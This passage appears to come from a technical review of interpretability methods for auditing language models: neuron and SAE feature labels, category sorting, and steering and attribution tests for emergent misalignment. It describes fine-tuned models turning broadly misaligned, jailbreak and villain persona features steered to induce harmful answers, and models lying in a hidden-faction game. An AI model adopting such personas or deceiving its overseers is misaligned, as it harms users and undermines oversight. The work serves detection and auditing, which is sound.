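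Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases matter because a vague label could be stretched to cover almost anything that activates a neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay says that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

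Cammarata found a language-model neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and translating the Bengali also revealed a link to "pr". He attributes much of what such checks don't explain to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

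That example shows why the 90% is hard to interpret. Cammarata counts such a chain as one job with offshoots, while a stricter judge might count a spelling pattern and home repairs as two. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes him calling the result "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Some OpenAI employees called the work historic. Mowshowitz takes a position in between and warns against reading the result as a jump from 1.7% of neurons understood to 90%.

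The 1.7% figure was for GPT-2 XL in 2023, when automated tools wrote the labels. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning. But the standard for understanding a neuron has changed along with the tools. Detection tests on held-out text, with difficult negatives, would show how much of the improvement is real.

Other work gives the neuron view some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input, and finds that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". The features that vary between training runs are concentrated among the other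 features. However, learned features still score higher than neurons on standard interpretability tests. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers trained a model with sparse, readable neurons and then trained an ordinary dense network to imitate the sparse model's MLP. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones, which is much closer to the older view of superposition.

Even if nearly every neuron has a single function, superposition could remain in the residual stream, where many auditors apply SAEs. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL all write into a stream with only 1,600 dimensions, so their directions must overlap.

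Neurons would have clear advantages over SAE features for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. They come with the model, so an auditor has no dictionary to train and no random seed or reconstruction error to account for. Fine-tuning also leaves their numbering intact, so an auditor can compare neuron 500 before and after. But the behaviour of interest may involve many neurons at once. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks form part of a plan to take over the world when they are active together. Cammarata also expects deception to consist of smaller parts, and argues that mapping the whole network may be easier than extracting one such concept from neurons that nobody has yet explained. An auditor who replaced SAE features with neurons would probably get more stable entries, but would then have to work out which combinations of neurons amount to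 something like GPT-4o's toxic persona.

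## Categories: sorting labelled features for an auditor

Comparing two models can leave an auditor with hundreds of labelled features, too many to investigate one by one. Sorting them into categories, such as refusal, persona, deception or formatting, helps the auditor decide which to examine first. A label describes a single feature, while a category is a group someone has defined for a purpose. An auditor can test a label against activation data, but whether a sales tactic counts as manipulation depends on how that category is defined. To test a category, the auditor checks whether people apply its definition consistently and whether the resulting groups help to find the behaviour the audit is looking for.

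### Defining a category

A category name can refer to the text that activates a feature or to what the feature makes the model do. "Deception" could cover both features that respond to stories about swindlers and features that lead the model to lie. In GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature with the automated label "OpenAI". The label would place it with features for companies, but when they amplified the feature, the model asserted that it was ChatGPT, which would place it under assistant identity. A dictionary with separate fields for inputs and outputs may therefore need a category for each field.

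Written definitions remove some of the ambiguity. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) defined two categories for features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. "Alignment" covers honesty, deception, flattery, power-seeking, harmful content, refusal and complex planning, among other things. "Style" covers punctuation, lists, headings, code layout, length and markers of formal or informal tone. They gave the definitions and Neuronpedia's labels to the language model DeepSeek V3, which sorted all the features for about $20. To check the results, one researcher sorted 300 labels from each Gemma model without seeing DeepSeek's answers.

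| Model | Category | Chosen by the researcher | Chosen by DeepSeek | Chosen by both | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Alignment | 51 | 49 | 27 | 0.448 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Style | 94 | 74 | 69 | 0.764 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Alignment | 38 | 51 | 27 | 0.548 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Style | 67 | 28 | 23 | 0.461 |

For alignment in the smaller model, DeepSeek and the researcher agreed on 84.7% of the labels, but a rule that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researcher on 83%. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, accounts for this imbalance. The researcher agreed with only about half of DeepSeek's assignments to the alignment category. Both worked from the labels alone, so these disagreements don't include any errors in the labels themselves. There was also only one human annotator, so we don't know how well two people would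 have agreed.

A definition's boundaries can matter as much as how well people apply it. The alignment definition does not mention sarcasm and the style definition mentions tone, so a careful sorter could file a sarcasm feature under style. But several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment in GPT-4o were for sarcasm.

### Filtering and rating

Sorting often begins with the removal of features that seem trivial. In *AuditBench* (2026), for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 discards low-level and syntactic features before an auditing agent sees the list. This saves a lot of reading, but the main experiment by Ferrao and colleagues suggests that it can discard something important. They kept the model's weights frozen and trained a small adapter that adjusts SAE features to make the model's answers match human preferences. They switched off the adapter's adjustments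 to one category at a time and measured how much the training loss rose.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with all adjustments | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without adjustments to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without adjustments to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapter worked largely through style features, so an auditor who had filtered them out would have missed most of what this training did. But the adapter damaged the models. In the researchers' examples, answers produced with the adapter ran words together without spaces. The larger model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero. Ordinary preference training might rely less on style.

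After filtering, a language model can rate the remaining features. Jiralerspong and Bricken asked Claude 4.1 Opus to describe each feature from its ten top-activating examples and, in the same answer, to say whether it was potentially harmful and why. They examined the flagged features first. *SAFER* (2025), which studies reward models (the models that score answers during training), uses GPT-4o to rate each feature's relevance to safety and keeps only those with the top score of 5. A strict cut-off gives a short list but loses borderline cases. With a looser flag, the auditor also needs to see why each feature was flagged. One of Jiralerspong and Bricken's features, for advice to give up gluten, dairy or sugar, counts as harmful because such advice can be medical misinformation, but an auditor who saw only the word "harmful" would probably imagine something worse.

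The number of alarming labels in a list also means little without a base rate. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to classify 129,130 features of Llama 3.1 8B by their labels, and 11,470 (8.9%) were marked as safety-related. At that rate, 200 features chosen at random would include about 18 safety-related ones, so finding 18 among the 200 most changed features would not be unusual. The rate depends heavily on the definition. The researcher in the Gemma study put 17% of the smaller model's labels under alignment, while Claude flagged only 3–4% of random features in the sleeper-agent experiments, where the topics were narrower. An auditor therefore needs to compare the list with a random sample of features from the same SAE, classified by the same judge using the same definition.

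People then review the remaining features, which is easier if they can sort them by more than one measure. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that lists features in a table. The columns include how often each feature is active and how often the model makes errors on the texts that activate it, and a button opens the full evidence. An auditor could replace the error rate with the rate of harmful answers. A pilot study assessed how five PhD students used the tool, but not whether they reached correct conclusions.

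### Ten features out of 131,072

Arditi and Chen (2025) did most of this sorting by hand in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice, which made both models broadly misaligned. They trained SAEs with 131,072 features on the original models and focused on the layer where steering seemed to affect misalignment most (layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen).

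To rank the features, they ran both versions of each model on medical questions and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer. They subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's to get a vector $\delta$, and compared it with every decoder direction:

$$c_i = \frac{d_i \cdot \delta}{\|d_i\|\,\|\delta\|}$$

The 200 features with the highest values went on to the next stage. This ranking shows which decoder directions align most closely with the direction in which the model moved. Unlike an activation shift, it does not use the SAE's encoder.

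Claude 4 Sonnet then read 16 top-activating examples of each feature, half from chats and half from pre-training text, wrote a description, and rated the feature's relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. The researchers also measured how far steering with each feature could raise the probability of the misaligned answer on 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet. They acknowledge that a feature could score well on this test merely by favouring option A. They used the descriptions, ratings and steering scores to help them inspect the 200 features, and selected ten from each model that they found particularly interesting.

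In Llama, these included several features for jailbreak personas and one for "grandiose, supremacist, and self-aggrandizing language patterns". The Qwen list included "sarcastic language patterns" and "descriptions of fictional antagonists and villains". The category was loose. One of the Llama features responds to requests for nonsense, and when the researchers steered with it, the model's advice for making money quickly began with folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time. One of the Qwen features responds to requests to glorify atrocities or harmful people and, according to Claude, is involved in "triggering AI safety refusal responses". An increase in that feature is a bad sign if it belongs under harmful content, but could be a good one if it belongs under refusal.

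The ten features rose more in models trained on bad medical advice than in those trained on good advice. But in Llama they also rose noticeably after training on good advice, which surprised the researchers. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat models strongly suppress these features and that any fine-tuning weakens that suppression a little. A commenter on the post proposed that narrow training makes a model worse in general, including at behaving as an assistant should. Whatever the reason, a rise in an alarming feature is not enough to show that the training data were bad.

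The researchers also compared the ten features with 100 random features from the whole SAE. This is weak evidence that they chose well, because they took the ten from the 200 features with the largest changes, and almost any ten from that list would have risen more than random ones. In a more useful test, they set the ten features to zero at the chosen layer and sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions. The misalignment rate fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, so these features contribute to the behaviour. But some misalignment remained, and the researchers describe no comparison with ten other features from the same 200, so the result does not show that reading the labels picked out the right ones.

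When the commenter asked whether another fine-tuning run would give the same list, the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 features appeared in all three runs, including all ten of the selected ones. In Qwen, 158 appeared in all three, but only five of the selected ten did. Qwen's selected features were therefore less stable than its full list, though with only ten features this could be chance. The SAE's training data may also affect which features are found. In an early comparison, an SAE trained only on pre-training text seemed to find fewer features relevant to misalignment than SAEs whose data included chats.

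### Sorting against a benign control

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026) made training on good data part of the ranking in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B Instruct and Gemma 3 27B Instruct. For each model and each of three fields (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one version on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers. The versions trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for those trained on good answers.

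They calculated each feature's activation shift on the 44 misalignment prompts from the GPT-4o study, using the benign version, not the original model, as the baseline. Suppose a sarcasm feature has an average activation of 0.1 in the original model, 0.3 after training on good medical advice and 0.5 after training on bad advice. Its shift is 0.2 instead of 0.4, because training on good advice also raised its activation by 0.2. This is a clear improvement, but it requires a harmless dataset that matches the harmful one, and an auditor who doesn't know what data a developer used would have trouble making one.

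For each field, the researchers took the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. They got labels from Neuronpedia, or from GPT-5-mini where there were none, and sorted the features by hand. Most did not seem to be related to alignment. They had to do with the structure of a conversation, the form of the prompt or particular tokens. The rest fell into similar categories in all four models:

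| Categories that rose | Categories that fell |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Refusal |
| Sarcasm | Crisis response |
| Manipulation | Empathetic language |
| Roleplay outside the assistant's role | Assistant identity |

The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. Features for prompt structure dominated the early layers, and features for output structure dominated the later ones. An audit of one badly chosen layer might therefore find none of these categories.

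The researchers selected 25 to 39 features per model, 126 in all, and steered with them. Steering with 25 of these features (20%) made a benign model misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent. The strongest, a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while the highest rate from fine-tuning was 35%. As in GPT-4o, a feature's rank by shift did not predict how well it steered the model.

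To find out whether the labels had helped, they also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same pool of most shifted features. For every feature they recorded the highest misalignment rate at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The averages were:

| Model | Features selected by label | Random shifted features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
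| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Each rate comes from 240 answers, so in Gemma 2 a selected feature produced about 11 misaligned answers on average, while it took about seven random features to produce one. Both groups came from the list of changed features, which makes this the best evidence so far that reading labels helps to find features that matter. However, the researchers gave priority to features that had changed in more than one field, which may account for some of the selected group's advantage. They also tried extra steering strengths on promising features, which gave those features more chances to reach a high maximum. Neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

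The features that fell were also useful, though a ranking of increases would leave them out. Strengthening one of them, a Llama feature for claims about the assistant's role, cut the medical model's misalignment rate from 22.92% to 1.67%.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 features that had induced misalignment. The top documents for features related to villains and domination were mostly about a few topics. Those for sarcasm and jailbreak features covered many topics, and for some features no single topic made up more than 10% of the documents. Topic categories would therefore suit the villain features but not the sarcasm features, which share a manner of writing. Fine-tuning on a feature's top documents raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned,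 even after the researchers turned them into questions and answers. A rise in one of these features can therefore be a false alarm even when steering has shown that the feature can cause misalignment.

### What an entry should record

The same study gives most of what an auditor would want to know about its strongest feature:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Feature 16410, layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B |
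| Title | Harmful Jailbreak Persona |
| Label | Requests or personas that try to put the assistant into an uncensored or evil mode |
| Rank by increase | Law 87, medicine 120, security 92 |
| Promoted tokens | immoral, unethical, sinister, sadistic |
| Added to a benign model | 62.08% misaligned, 9.58% incoherent |
| Subtracted from the misaligned models | Medicine: 35.00% to 5.42%. Law: 25.42% to 16.25%. Security: 27.08% to 6.25% |

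The ranks are worth recording because they show that a review of only the top 50 features would have missed this one in every field. But a rank doesn't measure the size of the change, so the entry should also give that separately for the harmful and benign versions. The entry also needs some of the activating passages, a detection score with the kind of negatives used, and the number of training runs in which the feature appeared.

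A field for doubts would also be useful. Here, it could note that the label describes what users ask for, while the steering results concern the model's answers. It could also note that some steered answers included disclaimers calling the cruel plans hypothetical, so it is unclear whether the feature makes the model malicious or makes it play a part. For the category, the entry should state the definition, who applied it, and what that person already knew about the model.

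Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose writing most of each feature's record once and reusing it. They train a single dictionary on several models together and label its features. To audit a new model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a new decoder, which shows how strongly the new model uses each feature. Each record lists this strength for every model instead of reducing the list to a word such as "shared". It also contains top-activating prompts, the positions of the active tokens and an automated description. Wu and Che treat the description as a hypothesis until researchers have tested it with held-out examples, altered prompts and interventions.

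Reusing labels saves less work for anything the reference models lack. A second dictionary covers whatever the first fails to reconstruct in the new model, and its features need new labels in every audit. These features may well be the ones an auditor cares about most. An auditor could also miss a harmful behaviour that all the reference models share, because it would look normal.

Wu and Che recommend that an audit report state the reference models, how the researchers built the prompts, their criteria for selecting features, the interventions they tried and any side effects. The selection criteria matter especially for a short list. Ten manipulation features would be a striking result if the reviewer had read only the top ten, but much less striking if the reviewer had picked them as the most alarming of several thousand.

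### How sorting by hand can mislead

In the studies of emergent misalignment, the people sorting the features knew which behaviour they were looking for. This makes it easier to notice a feature for villains and overlook one for mathematical notation, and it may also lead a reviewer to judge borderline features relevant. In the Gemma study, the annotator could not copy DeepSeek's answers because they were hidden, but still knew the purpose of the sorting. None of these studies gave the same list to one reviewer who knew about the behaviour and another who did not, so the size of this bias is unknown. A simple test would be to mix features that rose in the harmful model with features that rose in the benign one, and ask people to sort them without knowing which were which.

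Researchers also borrow categories from one another. Vetter and colleagues prioritised jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation and sarcasm because earlier studies had found them important. Three of the four Llama features they used to induce misalignment, and one of the five in Qwen, were already on Arditi and Chen's lists. Both groups used the same SAEs, so these are the same features. The overlap is good evidence that the features have similar effects with different training data and a different ranking, but weaker evidence that these are the most important kinds of feature, since Vetter and colleagues were partly looking for what Arditi and Chen had found. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise expected to find the Chinese and American ideological features because of earlier research, though they also found an unexpected copyright feature using their general harm flag. No one has measured how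 much an auditor would miss by using only borrowed categories.

The wording of a label can also change a feature's category, as the overlapping features show. Claude's label for Llama feature 130649 linked it to extremist rhetoric and hate speech, whereas GPT-5's label in the later study described it as over-the-top propagandistic praise. Both labels mention self-aggrandizing language, but the feature would probably be categorized as hate speech based on the first label and as something closer to flattery based on the second.

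How alarming a label sounds is a poor guide to the feature's effect. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with the feature labelled "Emphatic Discourse Framing", 15% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 7% for "Deceptive Entrapment Tactics". In Gemma 3, the rate for "Informal Expressive Register" was 11.7%, almost as high as the 12.5% for "Lethal Force Advocacy". These comparisons include only features that passed the manual selection and the steering test, so they cannot show how often features with bland labels are important in general.

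A feature whose label mentions deception may not even be active when a model deceives. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a faction and the others demand to know which side that player is on. All 38 models they tested lied about this at least once. In Gemma, features with automated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most examples of lying. Of the expected features, only one for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers call their findings preliminary, since some models played as few as two games, and they name only five features. But the result makes sense if these features represent deception as a topic. An auditor who watched only features labelled as deception could wrongly conclude that a model had not become more deceptive.

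The opposite mistake is to discard a feature because its label sounds dull. DeLeeuw and colleagues also gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for the features that differed most between cases where it made the trade and those where it refused. One was labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", and a reviewer would probably discard it as formatting. However, the wording of the prompts varied, so the feature may have reflected those differences rather than the decision.

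Vetter and colleagues' steering with random features is a more direct check on what reviewers discard. In Gemma 2 and Llama, the average misalignment rate was 0.06%, too low for any of the 50 features to have reached 5%. This is reassuring, but if ten of 200 discarded features could reach 5%, a random sample of 50 would still miss all ten about one time in twenty. The test also covered only emergent misalignment, so a discarded feature might drive some other behaviour.

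Li and colleagues tested selection by label less directly, as part of a method for choosing safety training data. They chose prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible, and defined those features in two ways. One version used the 11,470 features with safety-related labels, and the other used every feature that was active more often on the relevant safety prompts than on general ones, whatever its label. The two datasets made models about equally safe, but the Llama model trained on the label-based version refused 39% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 28% for the other version. For Qwen, the figures were 19% and 16%. Selecting by label seems to have missed features that help to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Selecting by activity also had faults. For example, it kept a feature for academic roles because harmful prompts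 are often framed as research.

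## Causal relevance: whether a labelled feature produces the behaviour

A feature is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing that feature alone changes how often the model shows the behaviour. Activation shifts and detection scores cannot establish this, because both come from running the model without intervention. A researcher has to intervene on the feature or estimate the effect of doing so.

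### From change and label to cause

An auditor reading a list of changed features may be tempted to reason as follows:

1. The feature is more active in the model that misbehaves, so it affects what that model writes.
2. The label describes the text that activates the feature, so it also describes what the feature does to the answers.
3. The label sounds harmful, so the effect is harmful.
4. The feature can produce the harm, so it did produce it.

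All four inferences can fail. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple counterexample to the inference from activity to effect. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not change the output. Ordinary prompts show only how a model responds to the combinations of activations those prompts produce, so two models could agree on every prompt and still respond differently to an intervention.

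They also describe a real case, in which Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected and ranked 39 features for this kind of task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

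A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can also mislead about how the feature affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that is active on the word "primary". Adding it at low or medium strength did not bring the concept into the model's text. At high strength the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes another Gemma feature, whose label concerned disclaimers about being an AI. Subtracting it reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as the label suggests. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect.

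A feature with a grim label does not necessarily cause harmful behaviour. One GPT-4o feature responds to grief-filled notices and makes the words "tragic" and "devastating" more likely, but adding it to misaligned models made them behave better.

A feature that can produce a behaviour may not be the reason a particular model shows it. Vetter and colleagues made a benign Gemma 2 model misaligned in 35% of its answers by adding a feature for prescriptive views about gender. Adding a feature for Machiavellian strategy did the same in 16% of a benign Qwen model's answers. Each was the strongest feature they found in that model, but subtracting it did not reliably re-align the misaligned version, presumably because the fine-tuned model's misalignment had another cause.

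### Adding, removing and estimating

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Adds the feature's direction to a well-behaved model | The feature could cause the behaviour | The strength may exceed anything that occurs naturally |
| Removing | Sets the feature to zero, or to its average, in the misbehaving model | The behaviour depended on the feature | Other features may take over, so a negative result proves little |
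| Attribution | Estimates the effect of removal from a gradient | The feature probably contributed to a particular answer | The effect may not be close to linear |

Subtracting a fixed multiple of a feature's direction can push the activation below its usual level and suppress a behaviour the feature did not contribute to, so it is not quite the same as removing the feature.

Experiments that add or subtract a feature need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. On Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions of the same size as their feature interventions cut the variety of words in the answers by about a third. To test whether the labels helped to choose the features, the comparison needs to use random features from the same list of changes instead, as Vetter's does.

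Limits on incoherent output are necessary because broken text can look like a change in behaviour. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly amplified a feature for metaphysical questions, 89% of the answers were word loops or nonsense. The share with philosophical vocabulary fell to 1.4%, which looked like suppression. The 10% limit that Wang and colleagues set on incoherence for GPT-4o is meant to exclude such cases, but it depends on how well the judge assesses coherence. With another feature, a standard detector found no broken answers among 96, but only 12 passed a stricter check of phrase repetition and vocabulary variety, compared with 89 without steering.

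Removing a feature, by contrast, can miss a real cause. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features one at a time, and the model still wrote normal recipes and instructions. When they subtracted all three together, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of about the same size and none of 360 for other groups of three features. An auditor who tested only single features could have dismissed all three. However, the difference between single and joint subtraction is partly due to the larger size of the joint change. When they subtracted one of the features hard enough to match that size, 1 of 90 answers had the same fault, and the error ranges for the two results overlap slightly.

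Researchers can also remove a representation throughout fine-tuning, which gives the model less chance to rely on it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers preceded by two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The activation differences gave a small set of directions, which are not SAE features. Removing these directions at every step of fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

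Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The zero after removal may therefore mean that the model learned very little, and not that these directions specifically make the narrow behaviour generalise. The result from adding the directions does not have this problem.

### Latent attribution

Steering every feature of a large SAE would take too much computation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with about 2 million features. Their method, latent attribution, estimates the effect of removing each feature without a separate run of the model.

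Take a prompt and one of the model's answers, and let $L$ be the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so that a lower $L$ means a more likely answer. At prompt token $t$ the activation is $a_t$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. For a feature with a decoder direction $d_i$ of length 1, $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how much of that direction the activation contains. Replacing this amount with its average changes the activation to

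$$a_t' = a_t - \big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)\,d_i$$

A first-order Taylor expansion treats $L$ as a straight line near $a_t$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ at $a_t$, then

$$L(a_t') - L(a_t) \approx g_t \cdot (a_t' - a_t)$$

and substituting the expression for $a_t'$ gives the attribution

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

A positive value means removing the feature would make the answer less likely. One backward pass through the model gives $g_t$ for every token, and each feature then needs only two dot products. The researchers average the result over the tokens of the prompt. They then subtract the attribution for a good answer to the same prompt, which cancels much of what the two answers share, and average over many such pairs.

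In an invented case with the three directions from the introduction, the activation is (5, 4) and the average is (3, 4). The gradient is (−0.3, −0.5) for a harmful answer and (0.1, 0) for a harmless one.

| Feature | Direction | Amount above average | Slope for harmful answer | Attribution, harmful | Attribution, harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
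| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.77 |

Feature 1 has an attribution of 0.6 for the harmful answer. Reducing the feature's activation to its average would raise $L$ by about 0.6, which would multiply the answer's probability by about $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.55.

Feature 2 has a steeper slope than feature 1, so adding one unit of it would raise the probability of the harmful answer more. But on this prompt feature 2 is at its average level, so it did not contribute to the answer and its attribution is zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly say that gradients alone are best for finding features to steer with, while attribution is best for finding what produced an answer. They therefore recommend using attribution on answers that the model itself wrote.

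Because the method is simple, it gives feature 3 too much credit. In the introduction, the SAE gave this feature an activation of 5 on both (3, 4) and (5, 4), so it is no more active here than on the average activation. It still gets nearly as much credit as feature 1, because the formula ignores the encoder and the two features' directions overlap. Steering would not expose the mistake, since adding feature 3 would also make the harmful answer more likely.

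### The two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to the two faulty models described in the section on labels. For the model trained on inaccurate health information, they collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. For the model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, they collected 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers. In each case they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and compared them with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a separate, well-behaved one.

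They then steered with every feature on both lists, subtracting it from the faulty model and adding it to the well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers in the misalignment study. As a baseline, they used the usual range of effects from random features. In both studies, the attribution list had more features that could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the other list did, and its average effect was larger. Besides the "provocative" feature, the leading features in the misalignment study included several that promoted words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

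Attribution also needs only the faulty model, so an auditor could use it without an earlier version. The researchers expect its advantage to grow with broader fine-tuning, because more of the changed features will then be irrelevant to any one behaviour.

The method requires examples of the behaviour, so it cannot discover a problem that nobody has seen. It also works best with prompts that produce the bad answer only some of the time. A sleeper agent that always misbehaves after its trigger, and never without it, would provide no such prompts. Because the researchers average over the prompt's tokens, the method would give no credit to a feature that activates only while the model is writing its answer.

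### When the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the current activation and the average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that it gives poor estimates on the flat part of an S-shaped curve. Suppose a feature with activation $p$ lowers $L$ by $3\sigma(p)$, where $\sigma(p) = 1/(1+e^{-p})$. If $p$ is 6 and its average is 0, removing the feature raises $L$ by 1.49. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the attribution is only 0.04, and a feature that the answer depends on would rank near the bottom.

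*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) offers a way to detect such cases. The method computes the next term of the Taylor expansion, which measures how the gradient changes, and divides its size by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example the ratio is about 3, so the method would flag the feature. Adding the second term once raises the estimate only to 0.18, but splitting the change into six smaller steps and repeating the calculation at each one gives 1.48, which is almost exact.

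Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the point of intervention, so an auditor cannot predict it from the component alone. Their correction, with five steps, reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. Another approach changes the rules for passing gradients backwards through the network. *RelP* (2025) reports that this approach matches the results of real interventions more closely than ordinary attribution does, particularly in the residual stream.

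The accuracy of ordinary attribution also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that attribution estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real interventions in one robot-control model and 0.089 in another. An auditor should therefore remove some features and measure the effects before trusting a ranking.

The evidence is more encouraging for SAE features in language models. Guo and colleagues tested four models on tasks such as recalling facts and simple arithmetic. When they removed single features, the gradient estimate correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases. A linear prediction from activations was right in only 17–35%, although this figure is lowered by their counting a prediction of no effect as wrong. They also steered with each feature at a strength based on its highest observed activation.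 The feature with the largest effect had the largest attribution in 16 of 28 comparisons, but ranked first statistically in only 3. At five times that strength, most of the real effects differed from the estimates by more than half. Attribution therefore predicts a feature's effect at its natural level better than its effect under strong steering. These tasks have short, fixed answers, so the results may not carry over to diffuse behaviours such as misalignment.

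### Features that fell

The search that found GPT-4o's toxic persona feature covered only features whose activation rose after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) uses the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. It adds each feature back to the misaligned models to test whether this restores good behaviour.

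Adding several of the features whose activation had fallen after fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers. Of the ten most effective, seven related to answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. The most effective was also the one whose activation had fallen most. Adding it reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas the other nine made answers less coherent. But a large fall predicted a feature's effect no more reliably than a large rise, since two of the ten ranked 860th and 950th by size of fall.

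The strongest feature, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, appears to represent the assistant's usual manner. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and it is the most active feature there. Adding it made answers clear and practical, while subtracting it made them abstract and whimsical. On web text, it responds to instructional writing, so an auditor who knew only that might interpret the drop in its activity as a change of style.

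Many of the features that could re-align a misaligned model did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. The toxic persona feature and others like it could both misalign the original model and re-align a misaligned one. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

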